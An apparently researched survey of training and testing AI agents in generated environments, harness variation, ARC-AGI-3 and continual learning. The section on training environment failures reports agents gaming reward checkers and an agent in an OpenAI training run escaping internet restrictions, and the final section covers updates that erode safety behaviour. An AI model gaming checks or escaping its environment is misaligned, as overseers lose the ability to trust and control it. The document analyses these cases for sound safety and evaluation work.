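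A second set of runs used tasks closer to office work. The designer wrote simulated tools, a database for them to change, and three to five user instructions that arrived one at a time. The player earned a reward only if it completed every instruction. After this training, the largest model improved on three tool-use benchmarks built by other groups, from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The gain was largest on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled the generated ones. Liu and colleagues did not compare this with training on a fixed pool of tool-use environments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the designer adapting. AgentScaler, an earlier system with a model of the same size, had a reported score of 61.8 on τ²-bench, well above SPADE's 52.6.

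The comparison was more thorough for games. When GPT-5.5, a stronger model, wrote a fixed pool of them, the 30-billion-parameter player averaged 53.0, no better than with RLVE. It averaged 53.2 when the designer had no memory of earlier games. When the designer was also untrained, the player's average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below its starting score, so bad environments can evidently be worse than none. The researchers chose each version's best checkpoint by its score on the same eight tests, which inflates all the scores, but the differences are large.

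### Dungeon levels and word problems

A language model can also design levels for a much smaller agent. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote levels for a PPO agent learning to play Craftax. The method, DiCode, picks an earlier level that the agent now solves at least half the time but whose existing variations are all still too hard. The language model receives that level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words, then writes it as code. The new level can supply better equipment, change how much damage monsters do or remove help the agent no longer needs. The agent spends a fifth of its practice in the ordinary game.

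At first, the agent ignored the goals of these levels and collected the easy rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating, so the language model couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent wasn't pursuing. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

After two billion steps, agents trained with DiCode averaged a score of 48.55 on 1,024 unfamiliar Craftax worlds. The best alternative, ordinary training on the unmodified game, averaged 41.59. The DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which no other agent managed. The average score fell to 42.82 when the language model chose only the goals, and to 41.12 when it had no information about the agent's progress, so most of the benefit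 came from reshaping levels to suit the agent.

The test worlds used the standard rules, and nobody tested the agents in another game. The results are therefore evidence that changing the rules during training can help an agent master one fixed game. Cornelisse's PPO agent averaged 162 in Craftax without generated levels, though it took ten times as many steps, so DiCode may reduce training without being necessary.

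*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single turn. The model rewrites problems from an archive and keeps those with high learnability, meaning those it solves sometimes but not always. Given a problem that asks how long fog takes to cover a city 72 miles wide, the model might move the fog to a laboratory, add an irrelevant sentence about rooftops, or change the answer by making the fog slow down as it advances.

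A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DÉJÀQ's evolved archive improved from 88.0% to 94.1% on school-level problems from the same templates used for the starting archive. Training on those templates at random instead lowered the score from 88.0% to 85.4%. On MATH-500, an independent set of harder problems, the model trained on the evolved archive scored 69.6% and the original model scored 68.0%. The margin of error was about four points on each, so there is no clear evidence that the gain carried over to problems built by others. DÉJÀQ also involves no tools or changing state, and by Zhang and colleagues' definitions it adds tasks without adding rules.

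### Changing the software around the model

The agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its memory. A model trained with one harness may learn habits that work only with that harness. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of the harness: the instructions, the tools, the format of results, the handling of memory and the working procedure. One version gave tools meaningless names and added tools that did nothing.

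With three versions of each of the five parts, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers trained on 18, chosen so that for any two parts, each of the nine possible pairings of versions appears in exactly two harnesses. Each task ran under two similar harnesses, so the model worked on the same problem in slightly different settings.

The table gives success rates for a 30-billion-parameter model on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office and file-handling tasks that members of the same group built. Neither model had trained with the coding assistant Claude Code.

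| Training | The standard harness | 18 unfamiliar harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 varied harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The varied training barely changed performance in the standard harness. It removed nearly all of the drop in the 18 unfamiliar harnesses, but only about a quarter of the drop in Claude Code. The gains also held when other people had built both the tasks and the harness. In Claude Code, the model's success rate on PinchBench was 51.5% before training, 50.3% after training with one harness and 59.8% after training with 18. On JobBench-Easy, a harder set of professional tasks, the rates were 7.0%, 10.1% and 14.2%.

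More variety sometimes made results worse. With a smaller model and the same amount of training, using all 243 harnesses worked worse than using the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. Training on 18 harnesses picked at random also did worse than training on the chosen 18, scoring 47.9% against 52.8% in unfamiliar harnesses on ClawGym-Bench. Widening the range of simulated robots could likewise reduce the gains from domain randomization.

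Bai and colleagues treat the harness as separate from the environment, but under Zhang and colleagues' test, a new harness would usually count as a new set of rules because it changes what the agent sees and which actions it can take. It does not change what happens to anyone else, so training with different harnesses could prepare the calendar assistant for renamed tools on Wednesday, but not for a system that starts emailing every guest.

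The benchmarks in all these studies are fixed games, with a checker and a fresh start for each task. The results show that training on some fixed games can improve performance on others. None of the studies changed the rules during a task or had an agent manage the same calendar for a month.

### How training environments fail

A generated task may be impossible, for example because it requires a tool that doesn't exist. Such a task mostly wastes compute, since every attempt fails and GRPO ignores the task. SPADE screens its tool-use environments anyway. A program restarts each environment under several random settings and runs all its success checks, and a language model judges whether some tool could satisfy each check.

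A wrong answer key is more harmful because it rewards mistakes. Röpke and colleagues used another language model to check their generated problems, and it classified 22% as invalid when the original model changed only the setting and 44% when the original model could also change the mathematics. Learnability helped to filter out invalid problems at first, but after training, the problems with the highest learnability were more likely to be invalid. For example, if the trained model solves a sound problem 98% of the time, that problem's learnability is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. If the model gives the wrong answer stored for a flawed problem 30% of the time, that problem's learnability is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so it stays in the archive. Röpke and colleagues suspect that a stronger model also has more difficulty writing problems that are both new and correct, and they recommend training the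 problem-writer as well as the solver.

An agent can satisfy some checkers without doing the task correctly. Turing's query about Alice checks only her access to one calendar, so an agent would pass if it made her an owner when she only needed to add events, or if it deleted Bob's meetings along the way. Turing's sample reward function adds a point whenever a tool call succeeds, so an agent trained on the total could list its calendars 50 times and earn about 50 points without giving anyone access. In an OpenEnv environment where a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The developers added a second model to judge the pictures, but its scores gave the first model too little to learn from.

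The scoring software can also fail. In a project to train a model to paint watercolours, Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, found that a painting got zero whenever the program that displayed it timed out. Suppose eight paintings all deserve 0.8 and one of them times out. Under GRPO, that painting gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so training pushes the model strongly away from a good painting. Paniego changed the program to report a missing score and leave such attempts out of the comparison.

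Generators also repeat themselves. Without documents to draw on, SPADE's designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of variety, 100 of its games had about as much variety as four distinct ones, compared with 68 for the designer that read documents. The player still improved on its starting score, reaching 53.5, but its best results came early. Even in the full version, which used documents, only about a third of the games ended up at a useful difficulty, where the player won between 20% and 80% of the time.

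An agent may also be able to get out of its environment. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had already strengthened its security after an earlier escape, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Restoring the database at the end of a run does not undo what an agent did outside the database, so the calendar assistant's designers should make sure its practice invitations cannot reach a real inbox.

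## Testing the agent in environments it has not seen

The calendar assistant may do well in every simulated office and still fail in a real one. Its designers can get some warning by testing it in offices they kept out of training. To learn whether it can handle new rules, they must hold out whole sets of rules, because testing it on new requests in a familiar office shows only whether it can handle new requests.

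Suppose they have built 60 simulated offices. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Sort the offices by their rules before dividing them up. If moving an event emails the guests in six offices, for example, keep all six out of training so that the assistant cannot have met this rule before.
2. Train on 40 offices, compare versions of the assistant on ten more, and leave the last ten untouched until the final version is ready.
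3. Give the assistant many requests in each office, and repeat each request several times from the same starting point.
4. Report the average result and, beside it, the average over the worst tenth of offices.
5. Find out whether the assistant failed because it lacked a skill or because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

The last ten offices have to stay untouched because the designers learn from test results too. Once they have changed the training to fix a failure in one office, a better score there is only weak evidence that the agent will do better in other offices.

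### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose two versions of the assistant each attempt 25 requests in each of the ten comparison offices. The worst tenth is then a single office. (Its score is the conditional value at risk with α at 10%, applied to offices.)

| | Success in nine offices | Success in the tenth | Average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% in each | 80% | 80% | 80% |
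| Version 2 | 88% in each | 8% | 80% | 8% |

A firm that doesn't know which kind of office it has would probably prefer version 1, since version 2 is slightly better in most kinds of office but nearly useless in one. But if the designers can recognise the tenth kind of office beforehand, they can install version 1 there and version 2 everywhere else, which raises the average to 87.2%. They would not think to do this if they had seen only the two averages.

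Chance also distorts the worst-tenth figure most. If an assistant had an 80% chance of success on each request in every office, the worst of its ten offices would still score only about 68% on average, because 25 requests is a small sample and the designers are picking out the unluckiest office. They should therefore test the worst office again with fresh requests. Version 2's two successes in 25 are much too few to be bad luck.

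Next they need to know why version 2 failed. Suppose the tenth office has clients on another continent, and the earliest free hour usually falls in the middle of the client's night. Version 2 may be unable to convert time zones, or it may have learned to book the earliest free hour whatever the client wants, which worked well enough in training. The designers can separate these explanations with two further tests:

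- They ask it what time 9 a.m. in the office is for the client. If it usually gets this wrong, it lacks the skill.
- They give it requests in the same office for which the earliest hour does suit the client, alongside others for which it doesn't. The second group are distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different bookings.

If version 2 converts times correctly, succeeds on the first group of requests and efficiently books the earliest hour on the second group, it has probably learned the wrong goal. Practice on requests like those in the second group might help, but more practice with time zones would not.

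### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an assistant attempts the same request several times, how often at least one attempt succeeds (its ceiling) can be very different from how often all of them do (its floor). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 18 language models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They are grouped into 136 families of four, and the questions in each family share the same task but differ in details such as names or layout.

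Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, the ceiling and floor for *k* attempts at one question are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A model that is right five times out of six has a success rate of 83% on one attempt. With four attempts, its ceiling is 100% and its floor, the chance that all four succeed, is 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply the floors of the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. If each floor is 33%, that chance is about 1%.

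| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one attempt, but their average floor was 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind when every attempt had to succeed. Refusals, which counted as failures, accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

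If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 70% of the time. In fact, all 16 succeed much more often, because the model mostly fails the same few questions every time. On average across the models, consistent failures account for about half of the shortfall, and the rest comes from questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. A single test will usually catch a consistent failure, and designers can then take that task away from the agent, but an occasional failure may appear only after release.

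Testing one wording is not enough either. Among the 12 best models, failures within a family of four questions were usually confined to one question, and failing one only weakly predicted failing the others.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody asked people the same question repeatedly. On one attempt, people correctly answered about 91% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the best models' scores on the full set.

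Which measure matters depends on the job. A coding agent with thorough tests can make 16 attempts and keep one that passes, so its ceiling is informative. The calendar assistant can't test 16 invitations on a client before choosing one, so its floor matters more.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games that each have their own rules. Nobody tells the agent the rules or how to win. Anyone can practise on 25 public games, but other games stay hidden for testing, so the agent is tested on whole sets of rules it has not seen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. It has to work out which cells form an object, what each action does and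 what counts as success. Early levels introduce the basic rules one at a time, and later levels combine them.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes in each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, so trying every action everywhere is a poor strategy. Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich, had won a preview of the competition with a brute-force program that searched among actions that changed the picture. Its members told the interviewer Tim Scarfe that the method stopped working once the organisers began to count actions.

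To score 100%, an agent has to complete every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve all the games, but most people would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The best verified score for a leading model on ARC Prize's hidden test games was 0.51% in March. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's table of results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every model. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one action to the next, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

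ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness. The table combines these figures with ARC Prize's own.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
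| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's average of 99.9% means that it averaged at least 99% on its worst tenth of the games, even if the whole shortfall fell there. With the standard harness, it averaged 62.7%, which it could have reached while scoring zero on more than a third of the games.

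A model can do well on static puzzles and still do poorly on these games. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles that a model solves from a few worked examples.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

The gap between the two columns is mostly due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness, which the company found by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations.

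OpenAI changed both settings so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between models fair. That aim is reasonable, although the same software can still suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize now reports results with two kinds of harness. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

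For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter mattered more than how much the model reasoned before each action. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter and the model's reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

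TNW also objects to a widely shared September comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the newer model scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points, and the adapter added about 37 more. So the headline "came from a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues' Schema has the model write a program that simulates the game, check it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan moves. Without changing the model's weights, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%, and it reached 98.98% with two Claude models. These are partly best-case scores, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a different model or setting and kept the better result. Elaborate tools don't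 always help. In an earlier round of the competition, Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its agent worse, according to ARC Prize's account.

The useful score for the calendar assistant's designers is the model's score in the harness they plan to release. To compare two models, they should run both in that harness, and test again whenever they change how the harness handles memory.

### Exploring without an exploration objective

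ARC Prize also runs a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, under much tighter conditions. Each entry plays hidden games for up to nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model.

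Frieder's agents explore by forming a hypothesis about the rules and testing it with a short batch of actions. They record the result in files that remain after the model's context fills up and is reset. The files list confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and scripts the agents may reuse. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, and the system has no learned exploration policy.

This is good evidence that general training and a memory can be enough for an agent to explore an environment with unfamiliar rules. Designers who start from a capable language model may not need the exploration bonuses that helped earlier agents in Montezuma's Revenge. Consistent with this, ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra represented each game as a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state.

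The evidence for how the model came to explore is weaker. One of Frieder's selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. The original model may also have trained on long tasks in which exploring first led to more reward later, as LaMer did in Minesweeper. In that case, training would have rewarded exploration without a separate objective for it. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, so we can't tell how much the notes contributed.

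A high score also doesn't prove that an agent tested its ideas. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a version of the same Qwen model on the public games and found that it stated rules but didn't test them. An agent can complete a level with a rule that happens to work there but fails on the next one. The scoring gives it little credit for checking the rule, because every exploratory action lowers its efficiency. To measure exploration separately, designers could build a level in which two rules fit everything the agent has seen and a single harmless action would show which is right. They could then record whether the agent takes that action before committing to a rule.

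ARC-AGI-3 is still easier than office work. As in LaMer's tasks, the agent can restart after a mistake and finds out when it has succeeded. Each game's rules also stay the same throughout, and its goal is hidden but definite. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test a different ability, coming up with new ideas.

The assistant's designers will therefore have to build part of the test themselves. They could simulate a week instead of a single request, leave Monday's mistakes in place, and change the calendar software on Wednesday without telling the assistant. On Friday, someone who knows what the user wanted should judge the resulting calendar.

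## Letting the agent keep learning after deployment

An assistant that passes the simulated week still has to work in a real office, where it will face changes its designers did not rehearse. They can freeze its weights, so that the policy they tested is the policy that runs, or let it keep adjusting them after deployment. The second approach is called continual learning, and it has no final policy. Most developers freeze an agent and retrain it once it gets noticeably worse.

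### When the best agents never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning. They start from a set of basic policies that the designers choose, such as every possible setting of one neural network's weights. A learning agent switches between these policies as it gains experience, and it has stopped learning once it behaves like one of them forever after.

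Abel and colleagues tested two agents in a maze that switched at random among ten versions, on average once in 1,000 steps, with different walls and rewards in each. Both agents ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result. One agent always moved its estimates a tenth of the way, while the other reduced this fraction to zero over time. The first agent earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising. When each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way, the old estimate loses 90% of its influence after 22 updates, so the agent's estimates soon reflect the new maze.

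Whether an agent ever stops learning, though, depends on which policies are in the chosen set. Suppose the calendar assistant has frozen weights and a memory, and proposes whatever time each client accepted last week. If the set includes policies with a memory, the assistant is following one fixed policy. If the set includes only policies like "propose mornings", the assistant may never stop learning. Abel and colleagues reply that computing limits and the choice of network usually determine which policies belong in the set. The example also shows designers that an agent can adapt to some changes through its memory alone.

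Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, name four sources of change after deployment:

| Source | For the calendar assistant |
|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | It books so many early meetings that clients begin to refuse them |
| The environment | The firm replaces its calendar software |
| The goals | After an illness, the user wants every evening free |
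| Novelty | A client asks for a kind of meeting that never came up in training |

They recommend continual learning for "measurable deployment", where the agent cannot find or represent the best policy but still receives a reward its designers can trust. They suggest identifying such cases by asking whether feedback keeps arriving, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is too slow, costly or limited.

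Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning. They object that people usually decide when it happens, while the agent could discover a better time for itself. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often to update an agent and who approves the update. The calendar assistant only partly meets their conditions, because its designers can count accepted invitations but cannot measure the value of a free evening.

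### Regret without a final policy

Bowling and Elelimy propose replacing average return with hindsight rationality. They model the world as a history process, a function that takes the agent's past observations and actions, plus its next action, and gives the probability of each possible next observation. The process need not have a compact state, and nobody can reset it. After each history, the agent in effect faces a new environment.

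The agent has a learning rule σ that picks a policy on the basis of its history. A deviation φ is a systematic change to those picks, such as "whatever you chose, propose afternoons". The regret for not having made that change is

$$\rho_T(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\phi(\sigma),h_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\sigma,h_t\Big]\Big).$$

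- $h_t$ is the history that the agent actually reached by time *t*.
- The first expectation is the discounted reward it would collect from there, up to *H* steps ahead, if it applied the deviation.
- The second is what it would collect from the same point by carrying on as it is.
- The sum and the division by *T* average this difference over all the situations the agent met. Discounting restarts at each *t*, so late situations count as much as early ones.

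An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them shrinks to zero or below over time.

Suppose that for the first 50 days a client accepts 80% of morning invitations and 60% of afternoon ones, and after that accepts 20% of morning ones and 80% of afternoon ones. The assistant sends one invitation a day and earns 1 point for each acceptance. For simplicity, let *H* be 0, so only the current day's reward counts. The deviation is to propose afternoons every day.

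| | Average over 100 days | Regret after 100 days | Regret after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always afternoons | 0.70 | | |
| Frozen on mornings | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Switches to afternoons on day 71 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The late switcher's expected score is 40 points from the first 50 days, 4 from the next 20 and 24 from the last 30, for a total of 68. Proposing afternoons throughout has an expected score of 70. The 2-point shortfall doesn't grow if the late switcher works for longer, so its average regret per day shrinks towards zero, while the frozen agent's rises towards 0.6.

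An agent's regret depends on which policies the designers compare it with. If the client's habits switched every 50 days, an assistant that always proposed afternoons would average 0.7 over each full cycle. Neither fixed policy does better, so the assistant would have no regret, even though an agent that switched promptly would average 0.8. To measure that gap, the designers would have to include a policy that changes over time, such as proposing whatever the client accepted last week.

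One of the three objections Bowling and Elelimy consider is that nobody can know what the deviation would have earned. They reply that if an agent sometimes acts as the deviation would, it can estimate this from its own record by giving those occasions extra weight. An agent that never varies its choices can't make this estimate. An assistant that proposes afternoons 5% of the time would count each such result 20 times. The method is sound for single choices, but the weights multiply over a sequence. Three afternoons in a row would get a weight of 8,000, and the estimate would depend on a few lucky or unlucky weeks.

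Another objection is that the deviation would have led the agent into different situations. Bowling and Elelimy answer that they deliberately measure only how much better the agent could have done in the situations it reached. This makes the measure computable, but it has a serious drawback. If the warehouse robot falls down the lift shaft on its first day, no policy can earn any reward afterwards, so its regret is zero on every later day. As *T* grows, the first day's contribution to the average regret approaches zero, so the robot counts as hindsight rational even though it was wrecked.

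The last objection, mentioned earlier, is that deviation regret does not rank agents. Bowling and Elelimy suggest that at most a partial ranking is possible, and the example of the wrecked robot shows why this is serious. Designers could use deviation regret to check whether an agent is adapting, but they would need a separate measure of what it has achieved or destroyed.

In practice, researchers still train agents on the older objective. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate cloud-hosted Android phones, and models the world as a history process. Files can persist from one task to the next, and resetting the phone doesn't undo a social media post. Yet the agents train to maximise expected discounted return, and the researchers periodically wipe the phones so that leftover changes don't make the tasks trivial.

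### Cursor and Lyft

Behdin and colleagues cite two commercial successes. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns

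$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

on average, so the model should speak up only when *p* exceeds 25%. The company releases a model, collects responses and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. For example, if users had accepted 250 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 253 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to about 537.

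The post describes no control group and compares the new model with the previous one rather than with a copy that stopped learning. This is evidence that training on users' responses helped, but it doesn't establish that training should never stop. GitHub took another approach with its own edit-suggestion model, refining it by reinforcement learning against a grader it built to judge suggestions.

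Lyft's case has a much better experiment. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that matches ride requests to drivers every few seconds. It estimates *V*, the amount that an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours, and corrects the estimate after each match:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\big),$$

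where *r* is the fare, *d* the length of the trip and *s′* the destination. Suppose a driver's position in Oakland is worth $225, and a $45 trip leads to a place worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $20 more than expected, and with α at 0.1 the estimate for Oakland rises by $2. In Miami, the estimates climbed above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later.

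Lyft tested the new system by switching whole regions between it and the old one for a month, discarding data from around each switch. It did not split riders between the two systems because both groups would have competed for the same drivers. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the new system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

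The control was Lyft's old matching method, which did not factor in the value of a driver's future position. The experiment therefore tested two changes together, adding that value and updating it continuously. Some earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values from past data and refreshed them once a week, and a version like that might have captured part of the gain. Neither company reports comparing a learning system with the same system with its learning switched off, which would show how much of the gain came from continued learning.

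### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, divide the prediction error of an agent with limited capacity into forgetting, the loss of useful information the agent once held, and "implasticity", the failure to take in useful information from a new observation. An agent that stops learning while its observations still contain useful information necessarily has implasticity error. Forgetting adds to the error only if the lost information would have helped predict the future, so the assistant can safely forget a client who has left for good.

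Neural networks often forget much more than that, because training on new material changes weights that old skills depend on. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better at similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while imitation may move the model arbitrarily far from it.

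Methods designed to limit forgetting can help outside the laboratory. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of Bosch maintenance data, in which 25 product configurations arrived over time and storing all the old sensor data was impractical. The methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is a closer comparison than Cursor's or Lyft's, but the models only made predictions and did not learn by choosing actions.

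Loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn anything new, is harder to notice because old skills may stay intact. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens (word fragments) at each turn. After every full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. For most models the extra languages helped at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. For a model with *P* parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, the decline began after about

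$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

turns. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so size helps but never removes the problem. The largest model had 314 million parameters, and the changes in learning speed were small, often a percent or two. Extending the formula to today's far larger models is a guess.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) argue that such experiments exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. Abruptness can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline, though a slower one in at least one model, when they mixed all eight languages from the start. But blending is an easy precaution. When the office changes its calendar software on Wednesday,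 the designers could train the agent mostly on old-calendar tasks at first and gradually raise the share of new ones.

Nobody has identified a single cause of plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights, inactive units and attention heads that attended to almost everything or almost nothing, but none of these consistently tracked the decline. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PPO, how much plasticity is lost also depends on how random the policy's actions are. Some remedies restrain the weights, and others reset units that contribute little. *AltNet* (2025) describes keeping several networks and resetting one at a time, so the others can keep working.

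### What a safety test no longer covers

When an agent keeps learning after deployment, a test describes only the version that was tested. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours. At that rate, an independent evaluator's results from Monday morning would describe a version about 19 updates old by Friday morning.

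Updates can make an agent less safe even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explains that fine-tuning a language model on such data can disturb the weights behind its safe behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the usual methods against forgetting protect a model's skill at tasks, but not necessarily its refusals. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its old policy on a new task, but this doesn't guarantee safety either, because a dangerous request may look nothing like that task.

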